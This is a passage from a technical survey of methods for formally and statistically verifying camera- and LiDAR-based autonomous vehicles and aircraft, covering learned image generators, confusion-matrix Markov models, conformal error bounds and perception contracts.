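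| Images and method | Verified | Collision found | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, three unrolled steps (2024) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, combined analyses (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, combined analyses (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 6,536 greyscale cells, backward analysis settled 3,774, forward analysis 2,208, refinement 551, and unrolling three. Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why unrolling settled so few. They do not claim that the bounds allow for every rounding error in the software that computes them.

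The benchmark tests perception less than the totals suggest. The equations of motion imply that the car stops in time from 3,776 of the cells even if it never brakes, so these cells are safe with any network. Backward analysis settled almost the same number, 3,774, so these are probably the same cells. It also settled every cell that Cai and colleagues had verified at twenty decisions per second, so their 2,669 proofs probably cover only starts from which no perception error could cause a crash.

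At the other extreme, about 3,300 cells contain starts from which even immediate full braking is too late. In the remaining cells, roughly 2,900, the outcome depends on the images. The 2026 procedure verified about 2,760 of these and found collisions in all the rest. This is still a substantial result, though the 2024 method also verified many of these cells at ten decisions per second, when it verified 5,739 cells in total.

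For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used a generator they designed and call a stochastic world model. The combined analyses settled over 80 per cent of the cells. Nearly all the unsettled cells had not yet been analysed, and the team estimates that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. By the calculation above, the unsettled cells probably include most of those in which the outcome depends on perception.

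The colour result also depends on replacing the benchmark's original perception network with a smaller convolutional one. The original uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, for which verifiers can compute only loose bounds. With a limit of 10 GPU-hours per network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the large attention network.

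### What the latents represent

A GAN's latents have no assigned meaning. Training samples them at random, and the generator learns to use them for whatever variation makes its images convincing. An engineer who restricts a latent to a range therefore can't tell which conditions the proof covers.

The image generator in the greyscale braking benchmark was built for four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, but both proofs restrict each latent to between −0.01 and 0.01. All four latents of a random draw fall in that range about four times in a billion. The 6,536 verified cells therefore apply to a camera that produces almost the same image every time at a given distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges will need faster methods.

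Geng and colleagues remove the latents altogether. Their deterministic world model computes one image from each state, so there is no noise to bound. They train it with two penalties. One is the difference between generated and recorded pixels, with more weight on pixels that change the controller's action when a patch covers them. The other is the difference between the actions themselves:

(C(g(s)) − C(o))²

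They compared this model with a GAN on a braking car and three standard control tasks. The deterministic model's images had 3 to 17 times less squared error, and the verifier's bounds on the margin of safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The difference in bounds was largest for balancing a pole on a cart, where their average width fell from 0.963 with the GAN to 0.014 with the deterministic model.

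The images in these tests came from fixed scenes, where a camera records nearly the same image each time it returns to a state, so a latent could only add variation that the real images lack. On a road, the lighting changes as the sun moves, and a generator without latents cannot represent that variation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large changes of lighting.

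The second penalty also makes the generator specific to one controller. When the researchers raised its weight to a thousand times their usual value, the actions stayed accurate but the images became much worse. They conclude that the model then fits the controller instead of the camera. After retraining the controller, an engineer would have to check the generator again.

The proofs remained difficult with narrower bounds. For a braking car whose brake strength also varied, 56 per cent of the starting set was still unresolved after 800 seconds of computing, even with the best of the splitting rules the team compared. That rule splits a cell along the variable that makes the controller's actions differ most between the two halves. On average, the generator and controller caused about two-thirds to three-quarters of the surplus in the reachable sets, and the equations of motion caused the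 rest.

The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues keeps latents but ties them to measurable quantities. For the colour braking benchmark, the single latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The team recorded 240 simulated drives in CARLA, each with a known sun height, and used 150 of them to train the generator to reproduce each frame from the distance, speed and sun height. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent can only rescale and shift the brightness of each colour channel and of the generator's last internal layer. An engineer can therefore read the range of the latent as a condition for use, namely any sun height in the town and weather of the recorded drives.

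These generators are small, with about 29,000 parameters for colour images compared with 3.9 million in the GAN they replace. On frames held back from training, the world model scored 0.82 on structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and the GAN scored 0.49. The world model had an advantage in this comparison because it was given each frame's sun height, while the GAN's latents stayed at their middle value. Also, nobody outside the GAN's team knows which frames it was trained on. On the taxiing images, the GAN's training data included the test frames, and the world model still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

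### Latents that change at every step

In the braking proofs, the latents may take any value in their range at every step, although the sun height stayed fixed within each recorded drive. Because the proofs assume nothing about how conditions change over time, they also cover impossible runs in which the sun's height jumps from one step to the next. When the latents have no meaning, letting them vary freely is also the only defensible choice, since nobody knows how quickly they change on a real drive.

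Such runs can cause false alarms, but these appear to be few in this benchmark. About 3,300 of the cells with collisions contain starting states from which no controller could avoid a collision, so impossible sequences can explain the collisions in at most about 200 cells in either version. False alarms could be far more common in a system that spends longer near unsafe states.

An engineer could instead treat the sun height as part of the state and keep it constant during a run. This would rule out runs in which the sun jumps between steps, but the proof would no longer cover drives on which the light changes. Limiting how much the sun height can change per step would be a compromise, but an engineer can choose a sensible limit only for a latent variable that has a physical meaning.

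### Learned noise on top of an ideal sensor

Instead of learning the whole image, a network can learn only what an ideal model gets wrong. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* splits the sensor into two functions. A known function g_c gives the ideal measurement, from geometry or a simulator, and a learned function g_n alters it to resemble real data:

g(s) = g_n(s, g_c(s), δ)

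where δ is the strength of the disturbance, such as the amount of blur. The learned part can be small because it does not have to reproduce walls or roads, and an engineer can combine the same ideal model with different disturbances.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of disturbance because networks learn them differently. Blur and contrast changes vary slowly from one state to the next, and an ordinary generator can imitate them. A LiDAR beam that bounces off a shiny surface causes a sudden change. One beam may measure 2 metres while its neighbour returns the scanner's maximum range. Because a generator is a continuous function, it also produces every distance in between these two states, and the verifier has to handle all those measurements even though no real scanner would return them.

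For sudden changes, the team therefore trained a classifier to predict whether each beam is lost. The model sets lost beams to the maximum range and keeps the ideal value for the rest. The training data came from Ivanov and colleagues' runs with the small racing car. The team verified that the car drives safely in the model with learned beam losses when a second network cleans up the scans before they reach the controller. They also verified that a simulated car reaches the top of a hill under blur and changes of contrast.

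The paper also has a better way to compare a sensor model with real data than counting pixel differences. If the model loses a beam next to the one that was lost in reality, the measurements differ greatly, but the car may steer the same way. The team therefore feeds the real and modelled measurements to the same estimator or controller and compares the outputs. The team also compares how many runs end in an unsafe event with real measurements and with modelled ones.

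### The gap between the generator and the camera

All these proofs concern a system in which the generator has replaced the sensor. Cai and colleagues write that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera. For both benchmarks, the images that serve as "real" also come from a simulator. A proof about an actual aircraft or car would have to account for how the generator differs from the simulator and how the simulator differs from the world. The racing-car model is an exception, since its noise comes from real scans.

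The average errors that these papers report are not enough to extend a proof from generated images to recorded ones, because a proof needs a limit that also holds in the bad cases. In Geng and colleagues' braking test, the braking commands for generated and recorded images differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone could show that the two commands never differ by more than ε, the verifier could widen each range of commands it computes from [u_min, u_max] to [u_min − ε, u_max + ε]. A safety proof for the wider range would also hold for the recorded images.

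Data can support such a limit only with some probability. Conformal prediction, one suitable method, derives error limits from a sample without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose an engineer compares the commands for 999 randomly chosen images and takes the largest difference as ε. The difference for the next image from the same source then exceeds ε with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. At twenty images per second, this bound still allows the difference to exceed ε once every 50 seconds on average.

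Comparing whole drives is better. For each of 99 drives, the engineer runs the surrogate system and the real one from the same start and records the largest distance between their states. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its largest distance has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all 99 recorded ones. Enlarging the reachable set by the largest recorded distance makes the proof apply to the real system, with 99 per cent probability for each drive. This requires a collection of real drives, and a new collection whenever the conditions change.

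Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound of this kind on the deviation between the two systems as future work. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification* likewise lists a probabilistic bound on the error of its sensor model as future work. Mitra and colleagues describe related work in which researchers used conformal prediction to design a controller for a simulated racing car with noisy LiDAR, and guaranteed safety with 75 per cent probability. Mitra and colleagues expect labelled images from real drives to remain expensive, and suggest research on combining a small number of them with large amounts of simulated data.

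## Probabilities of perception error measured on data

An engineer can measure how often a network errs on a set of labelled images, even without a model of the camera. These error rates give a probabilistic perception abstraction, which is a table containing, for each true state s, the probability α(s, ŝ) that the network returns the estimate ŝ. The table replaces the camera and the network, h(g(s, e)), in the closed loop. Its size depends on the number of states and estimates, so the method works for networks far too large to verify.

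### From counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such tables for TaxiNet from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. They divided the heading into three bands and counted how often the network put an image in each:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
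| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Developers call this a confusion matrix and routinely compute one when they test a classifier. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. If the aircraft points straight ahead, the network recognises this with probability

4,748 / (4,748 + 2,139 + 148) = 0.675

It returns "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A second table covers the five bands of distance from the centre line.

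Overall, the network chose the correct band for 62 per cent of the offsets and 70 per cent of the headings. These figures are low partly because a small error near the edge of a band can put the estimate in the wrong band. For example, one band ends at 1.6 metres, so an estimate of 1.5 metres counts as an error when the aircraft is 1.7 metres from the line. The average errors were 1.2 metres in offset and 7.9 degrees in heading.

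The controller and the aircraft's motion use the same bands. At each step, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right, and the aircraft moves to a new pair of bands. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of all the estimates that lead there:

P(s → s′) = sum of α(s, ŝ) over every ŝ with f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. For an aircraft on the centre line pointing straight, the two tables give a probability of 0.61 that it continues straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. The 0.61 includes cases where two errors cancel out, such as an estimate that the aircraft is right of the line but already pointing left.

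A probabilistic model checker then computes the chance of failure. Let x_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It starts with x₀(s) = 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, and repeats

x_{k+1}(s) = sum over s′ of P(s → s′) x_k(s′)

The team used a model checker called PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

In a hand calculation with the published model, an aircraft starting on the centre line has a probability of about 0.009 of leaving the taxiway within three steering decisions, and 0.017 of exceeding the heading limit. Nearly all of the 0.009 comes from one sequence, in which the aircraft wrongly turns right (probability 0.27), continues towards the edge instead of correcting (0.20), and does so again (0.17).

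### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that runs while the aircraft is taxiing. Using 5,554 other test images, they looked for patterns in the values of the network's last internal layers that occurred only when an estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after ten failures in a row.

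Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent pass the check. On those images, accuracy rises to 66 per cent for the offset and 76 per cent for the heading. In the same three-decision calculation, the probability of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.009 to 0.004, and the probability of exceeding the heading limit falls from 0.017 to 0.008. The modest gain in accuracy roughly halves both probabilities because a failure in the model requires several errors.

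These results treat the measured frequencies as exact. Sampling error is small for the 7,035 images with a straight heading, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.675 runs from about 0.66 to 0.69. But only 398 images show an aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, and the network recognised that position in 101 of them, which gives a wider interval of about 0.21 to 0.30. The positions nearest the edge, where errors matter most, have the fewest images.

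The team therefore computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities themselves, at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. This computation is much harder than the first one, and the tool could not handle more than three decisions within two hours. It reached three only because the team left out every type of error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but that is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.0014. In the one case where the team could compare, including such errors changed the interval very little.

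### Tables that match the controller's decisions

A single table for all distances works poorly for a driving system, because missing a pedestrian matters more at 10 metres than at 40. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on their 2021 and 2023 papers, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray make a separate table for each 10-metre range. The Markov chain then uses the table for the car's current distance.

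The example is a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. The error rates come from testing PointPillars, a network that detects objects in LiDAR scans, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving data. PointPillars correctly detected 64 per cent of pedestrians within 10 metres, 66 per cent between 11 and 20 metres, and about 60 per cent between 31 and 40 metres.

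They also used a second kind of table, which counts whether the network is right about the propositions the controller uses, such as "there is a pedestrian at this distance". If five people are waiting and the network detects four, an ordinary table records four successes and a miss. The controller would brake either way, because its decision depends only on whether anyone is there.

This can make the network look better than it is, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car makes the proposition true even if the network misses the one in front. The researchers therefore divide each distance range into patches about as wide as a car and check the proposition in each patch. For a waiting pedestrian, the calculated probability that the car behaves correctly then lies between the probabilities calculated from the other two kinds of table.

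The requirement not to stop unnecessarily also affects the choice of detector. Engineers often tune a detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible, accepting more false alarms. In this example, this tuning does not always raise the probability of meeting the whole requirement, because false alarms make the car stop at an empty crossing.

The calculated probabilities were well below the 0.999999 or more that people often expect of such systems. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the detector using only one type of sensor and the model leaving out tracking, which real driving software uses to remember an object that it misses in a single frame.

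### Errors that persist

Multiplying 0.27, 0.20 and 0.17 in the TaxiNet example assumes that the network's errors at different steps are independent, given the state. But successive camera images show the same scene in nearly the same light, so whatever caused one error is likely to cause another.

Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses a pedestrian three times in a row, and the detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians at each of the distances concerned. The crash probability depends on how the misses are related:

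| Relation between misses | Probability of three in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| After each miss, a 90 per cent chance of another | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| The same pedestrians missed every time | 0.1 |

All three detectors have the same confusion matrix, but their risks differ by a factor of up to 100. Similarly, the probability of the sequence that leads off the taxiway could be as high as 0.17, rather than 0.009, and still be consistent with the TaxiNet tables.

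Assuming independence can also make a system look worse than it is. If a single miss causes a crash, the crash probability is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 when misses are independent and 0.1 when they are fully persistent. But engineers usually design systems to survive isolated errors, and assuming independence makes those systems look safer than they are.

TaxiNet's run-time check also depends on the assumption of independence. If 17.9 per cent of images fail the check independently, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But when an aircraft faces into the sun, ten images in a row might fail because nothing has changed between them.

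Persistence also makes a confidence interval too narrow if it is computed as though every observation were independent. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and contributes 40 scans, so the 6,019 scans come from about 150 scenes. The same pedestrian waiting at a corner can be counted in the table 40 times.

One remedy is to add memory to the model, with one row for a miss that follows a miss and another for a miss that follows a detection. This requires recorded sequences instead of separate images, and the number of rows grows quickly with the length of the memory. Mitra and colleagues note that many of the methods in their survey treat perception as memoryless, and leave models of its behaviour over time to future work.

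### Separate tables for light and dark

Another remedy is to identify the errors' common cause and make a separate table for each of its values. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for light. It divides the TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set. The network estimates the heading band correctly for 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. It also has a consistent bias in the dark. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading as left in 621 images and as straight in 499.

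The method calls 20 steps under one condition a scenario. For each scenario, it computes the probability of failure from every starting state and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Multiplying these results as matrices gives the failure probability for any sequence of scenarios. The following figures are for two scenarios in a row, and they allow up to one run in ten to start away from the centre line or at an angle to it:

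| Light | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is for a single table made from all the images. Its value of 0.307 might be a fair average over many flights, but it overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and does not show that the system is unusable in the dark.

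An operator may not know in advance when the light will change. The paper therefore derives a bound for any order of scenarios. Let φ be a condition on the distribution of starting states. Suppose that from every distribution that satisfies φ, each scenario leads to failure with a probability of at most ε, and that the runs that survive again satisfy φ. Then the probability of failure during k scenarios, in any order, is at most

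1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For switching between bright and dark, the team found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. The bound is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. The 0.52 can be lower than the 0.551 in the table because φ excludes some of the bad starts that the table allows. For bright light alone, ε = 0.01 is possible, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten scenarios.

The team applied the same method to a simulated racing car with LiDAR, using one scenario for each type of track segment. For tracks made only of straights and right turns, they could prove the bound with ε = 0.13, but adding left turns raised ε to 0.74. They caution that these high absolute values come from very simplified models. An engineer can still tell from the comparison that left turns need work first.

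Using separate tables for bright and dark conditions removes light as a shared cause of errors, but the method still treats successive errors within each scenario as independent. A wet taxiway or a dirty lens could make errors persist in either condition. The bound also assumes that the light changes only between scenarios, and only between bright and dark. Covering dusk would require a third set of images.

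### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Even if errors are independent, a table can mislead because each row covers a whole band of states. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a braking car and an artificial detector whose true detection probability is known to be 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40. A single row for that band would contain roughly 0.5, which is too optimistic at 40 metres.

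Their method replaces each probability with a range. It first computes a confidence interval from the counts in each band. For 95 per cent confidence in a whole table of 20 bands, each interval needs 99.75 per cent confidence, so that the chances of error add up to no more than 5 per cent. The method then fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval, at both ends, by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that band. For the band from 30 to 40 metres, this adds about 0.24 at each end.

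The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability may take any value in its range. The model checker finds the values that make failure most likely. Broader bands contain more images, which narrows their confidence intervals, but they also need more widening.

For a car that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the calculated range contained the true probability of safety at every band width the team tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bands were very narrow. This test favoured the method, because the artificial detector follows exactly the type of curve that the method fits. The guarantee requires that the true detection probability vary no more within a band than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their experiments, which also included a real detector, YOLO11,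 in the CARLA simulator.

Using a range for the probability of a miss does not account for misses that persist. If that probability lies between 0.08 and 0.12, an interval model puts the probability of three misses in a row at no more than 0.12³, or about 0.0017. If the first miss always leads to the next two, the actual probability could be as high as 0.12.

### Checking the model in a new environment

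All these tables describe the conditions in which someone collected the images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test of whether a model built in one environment also fits another. Their procedure produces three numbers:

1. From data collected in the original environment, compute ranges that contain the true error probabilities with confidence 1 − α.
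2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability, over all values in those ranges, that a run satisfies the safety property. Call it 1 − β.
3. Collect new data in the intended environment, and compute the probability 1 − γ that its error probabilities also lie within the ranges.

The third step is Bayesian, meaning that it updates a belief about the unknown probabilities as data comes in. For each state, the method first treats every possible row of the table as equally likely. It then applies the new counts, draws many rows from the updated belief, and records the share that fall within the ranges.

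The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, each run in the new environment satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β. If β is 0.01 and γ is 0.3, for example, the guarantee is that at most one run in a hundred fails, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it does not apply to any run in the new environment. The number α has the same role for the original environment.

A smaller α gives wider ranges, which are more likely to include the new environment, but it also lets the model checker assume worse errors, which lowers the guaranteed safety.

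Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target without hitting a barrier. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting point. The vehicle succeeded in every run across four sets of runs in the unchanged environment, so the guarantee was cautious. The guarantee also depended heavily on how finely the team divided the state space. In one comparison, reducing the cell width from 1 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.695.

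In the four unchanged sets, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. The team then added a constant error to the position estimates in ten further environments, where the vehicle succeeded in 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs and 1 − γ was always zero. The measure separated the two groups perfectly, but the team had left out smaller errors because it could not clearly classify those environments as inside or outside the model, and these unclear cases are where an engineer would most need help.

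The reported values of 1 − γ are also medians over all states, so the model may fit less well in half of them. The theorem behind the guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the method. The team considered using the worst state instead of the median, but decided against it because states with little data would dominate the result. With the median, a vehicle could get a good score even if the model fits badly in the few states where a crash begins.

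A second test used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must gain momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both states the car was already moving fast and was only a few steps from the goal. In both tests, the model draws new environmental conditions at every step, so, like the earlier models, it assumes that errors are independent.

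### Error bounds that depend on the state

A bound on the size of the error can avoid the assumption of independence between steps. Conformal prediction, which can limit the difference between a surrogate and a real camera, can equally limit the difference between the estimated and the true state. A verifier then computes the reachable set by allowing every estimate within the bound. (Engineers can also work in the other direction and derive a non-probabilistic bound from the safety property.)

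The bound has to hold at every step of a run. Suppose the error in the estimate exceeds it with a probability of at most 1 in 2,000 at each step. Over 100 steps, the probability that this happens at least once is at most 100/2,000, or 5 per cent, however the errors depend on one another. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 suitable images to support such a bound for a single step.

A single bound for all states tends to be too loose. If a network is accurate to half a metre near an obstacle but only to 6 metres far away, the verifier has to allow for a 6-metre error even when the car is close. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite et al., 2025) therefore lets the bound vary with the state. On the mountain car, this gave significantly smaller reachable sets than the best earlier conformal methods, whose bounds vary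 with time.

Like smaller bands in a table, smaller regions fit the error more closely but contain less data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. In two case studies, its results were less conservative than those of earlier methods.

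A proof that relies on these bounds covers only runs in which every error stays within them, so it cannot show that a system would survive an isolated large error. For the detector that misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, an analysis that assumes nothing about how misses are related cannot show that the risk of three misses in a row is below 0.1. An engineer needs data on how errors follow one another to justify a smaller figure.

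## Perception requirements derived from the system's safety property

Engineers can use an error table for a particular network to calculate a probability of failure. They can also work in the opposite direction, using the safety property, the controller and the equations of motion to calculate how wrong an estimate may be before the system becomes unsafe. For the car that brakes at an estimated 35 metres, this gave a limit of 10 metres on the overestimate at 20 metres per second. The calculation proves that the system is safe if the perception errors stay within the limit.

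Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Let K be the controller and the physical system, N the camera and the network, P the safety property and A an assumption about the estimates. Then

if K satisfies P whenever A holds, and N satisfies A, then K and N together satisfy P

The first condition involves no images and no network, so ordinary verification tools can often prove it. All the difficulty moves into the second.

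An engineer could instead begin with what a verifier can prove about the network. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal that groups a network's inputs into regions where the network behaves predictably, proves a property for each region with Reluplex, and uses these properties as the network's contract. The network provably satisfies this contract, but the contract may not be enough to make the system safe. Local robustness, for example, does not limit the error of the original estimate. Starting from P avoids this problem because any A that the calculation produces is sufficient by construction.

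### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the estimate ŝ. It holds for estimates that the system can tolerate in state s. The simplest contract is |s − ŝ| ≤ r, with one radius r for all states, but Mitra and colleagues consider this too restrictive when conditions vary widely. Most contracts therefore allow different errors in different states. A contract has to meet two conditions:

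- Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any estimate that M allows.
- Conformance: the real camera and network never return an estimate that M forbids.

The proof of correctness uses an invariant, a set I of safe states that includes every starting state and that the system never leaves. Engineers first establish I for a controller that receives the exact state. They then prove that

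for all s in I and all ŝ with M(s, ŝ): f(s, π(ŝ)) is in I

The system starts in I, and each step keeps it there, so by induction it never reaches an unsafe state.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, apply this to a simulated electric car in a straight lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software turns them into an estimated distance d̂ from the centre line and an estimated heading error ψ̂. At speed v, the controller sets the steering angle to

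δ = ψ̂ + arctan(0.45 d̂ / v)

up to a maximum of 35 degrees. The invariant requires that √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never increase.

As an example calculated by hand, suppose the car travels parallel to the centre line, 1.2 metres from it, at 2.8 metres per second. The invariant then holds as long as the car does not steer away from the line. With exact estimates, the controller steers 10.9 degrees towards the line. If only the heading estimate is wrong, it can therefore be off by up to 10.9 degrees in the harmful direction. If only the distance estimate is wrong, any value on the correct side of the line is acceptable.

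At 10 centimetres from the centre line, the tolerance for the heading falls to 0.9 degrees, so a tiny error breaks the invariant even though the car is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the invariant to let √(d² + ψ²) rise again as long as it stays at or below 1. Since every run starts within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of the centre line, the car still stays within about 1.23 metres of it, inside the lane's 2-metre limit.

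### Fitting a contract to a network

Many contracts satisfy the correctness condition, including one that allows only perfect estimates. A useful contract also has to allow the estimates the network actually returns.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) divides the states into regions and fits a linear function to the network's estimates in each. This function captures systematic bias and gives the centre of a ball of permitted estimates. The safety property determines the ball's radius. An optimiser finds the nearest estimate that would take the system out of the invariant, and the radius is set just below the distance to that estimate. In some conditions the balls contained more than 90 per cent of the network's estimates, but in parts of the state space they matched the network poorly.

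A ball is an awkward shape here because it has to extend the same distance in every direction, while errors in the lane example are harmful in only one. Astorga and colleagues instead use decision trees, nested if-then rules made of linear inequalities. A learning program proposes a tree that includes all the acceptable estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair (s, ŝ) that the tree allows and that breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, the program adds the pair as a negative example and proposes a new tree.

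The comparison of the two methods used the car at a fixed speed, with 40 regions. In the table, a region is "clean" if every training estimate in it preserved the invariant. The test images came from a wider range of roads than the training images.

| | Balls | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 | 38 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
| Acceptable training estimates included, clean regions | 94.7% | 100% |
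| Acceptable training estimates included, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, clean regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, other regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

The main experiment used 24,144 simulated training images from three types of road, by day and at dawn. With the relaxed invariant, 30 of the 40 regions were clean. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the method found a contract for all 40 regions. For a farm robot that drives between crop rows 76 centimetres apart, it found contracts for all 25 regions, 14 of which were clean.

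These results do not prove that the car stays in its lane. The theorem requires every estimate on every possible run to conform, and in the other ten regions some training images already led to harmful estimates. Astorga and colleagues call the present system evidently unsafe because, when the car is near the edge and faces away from the centre line, the network often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. Some of the correctness proofs are also incomplete, because rounding and approximated trigonometric functions sometimes led the solver to return only false counterexamples, and the team then accepted the contract anyway.

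Checking a contract is a stricter test than watching whether the car stays in its lane. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of three, but LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller keeps the car pointed towards the middle lane. At low speed this error does not break the invariant, and the car would pass a test drive. The estimate still violates the contract, because the same error would break the invariant at a higher speed.

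### Why a network verifier cannot check conformance

A network verifier needs a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, but M refers to the true state s, which is neither an input nor an output of the network. To link s to the images it must check, the verifier would need the function g, which maps states to images. With a geometric or learned model of g, it could prove conformance, but only for the images that the model produces.

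Researchers therefore test conformance on images with known true states. Suppose they draw n independent samples, and a share p̂ of the estimates satisfies the contract. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true share is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with confidence 1 − δ. This is the main weakness of the whole approach. The safety theorem requires a share of exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish, and the inequality applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe, because the sampled states and conditions may differ from those in actual use.

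### Finding the conditions in which an aircraft can land

If no contract makes the system safe in all conditions, an engineer can look for a smaller set of conditions in which one does. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates this search for an aircraft that lands by camera. In the simulation, the aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway.

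The conditions consist of two numbers. One is the intensity of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale. The other is the angle of a spotlight that represents the sun, from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway. The search starts with this full range and works as follows:

1. Sample images under the current set of conditions. Fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 91 per cent.
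2. Compute the reachable set of the aircraft, allowing every estimate in the contract.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the corridor, return the current conditions as safe. If at some moment it lies completely outside, return a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the starting positions into smaller sets, remove the conditions under which the estimates are worst, and start again.

After twelve rounds, the search had removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a region with nearly normal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, where glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 remained in the safe set because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who set separate limits for light and sun angle would have missed this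 interaction.

Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings under the remaining conditions, and all 30 stayed in the corridor. Of 10 landings under the removed conditions, 8 left the corridor. For a second set of starting positions, the search returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

The simulations support the choice of conditions better than the proof does. The final contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. On the 30 successful landings, 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates satisfied it, or about 14 violations per landing, so the theorem's condition fails on a typical landing. One of the 30 flights also left the computed reachable set. Thirty successful landings alone are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

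More data of the same kind would not easily close this gap. Even if all 40,000 sampled estimates had conformed, the violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000, at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 estimates per landing, up to one landing in 13 could then contain a violation.

A second study used a drone that flies through gates in a simulated laboratory with varying light and fog. The drone's perception software was so sensitive to conditions that the team aimed for only 70 per cent conformance. The drone completed all 20 simulated flights under the conditions the search had found safe and failed 19 of 20 outside them. In both studies, the search worked well at separating good conditions from bad ones.

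### The weakest assumption about a network

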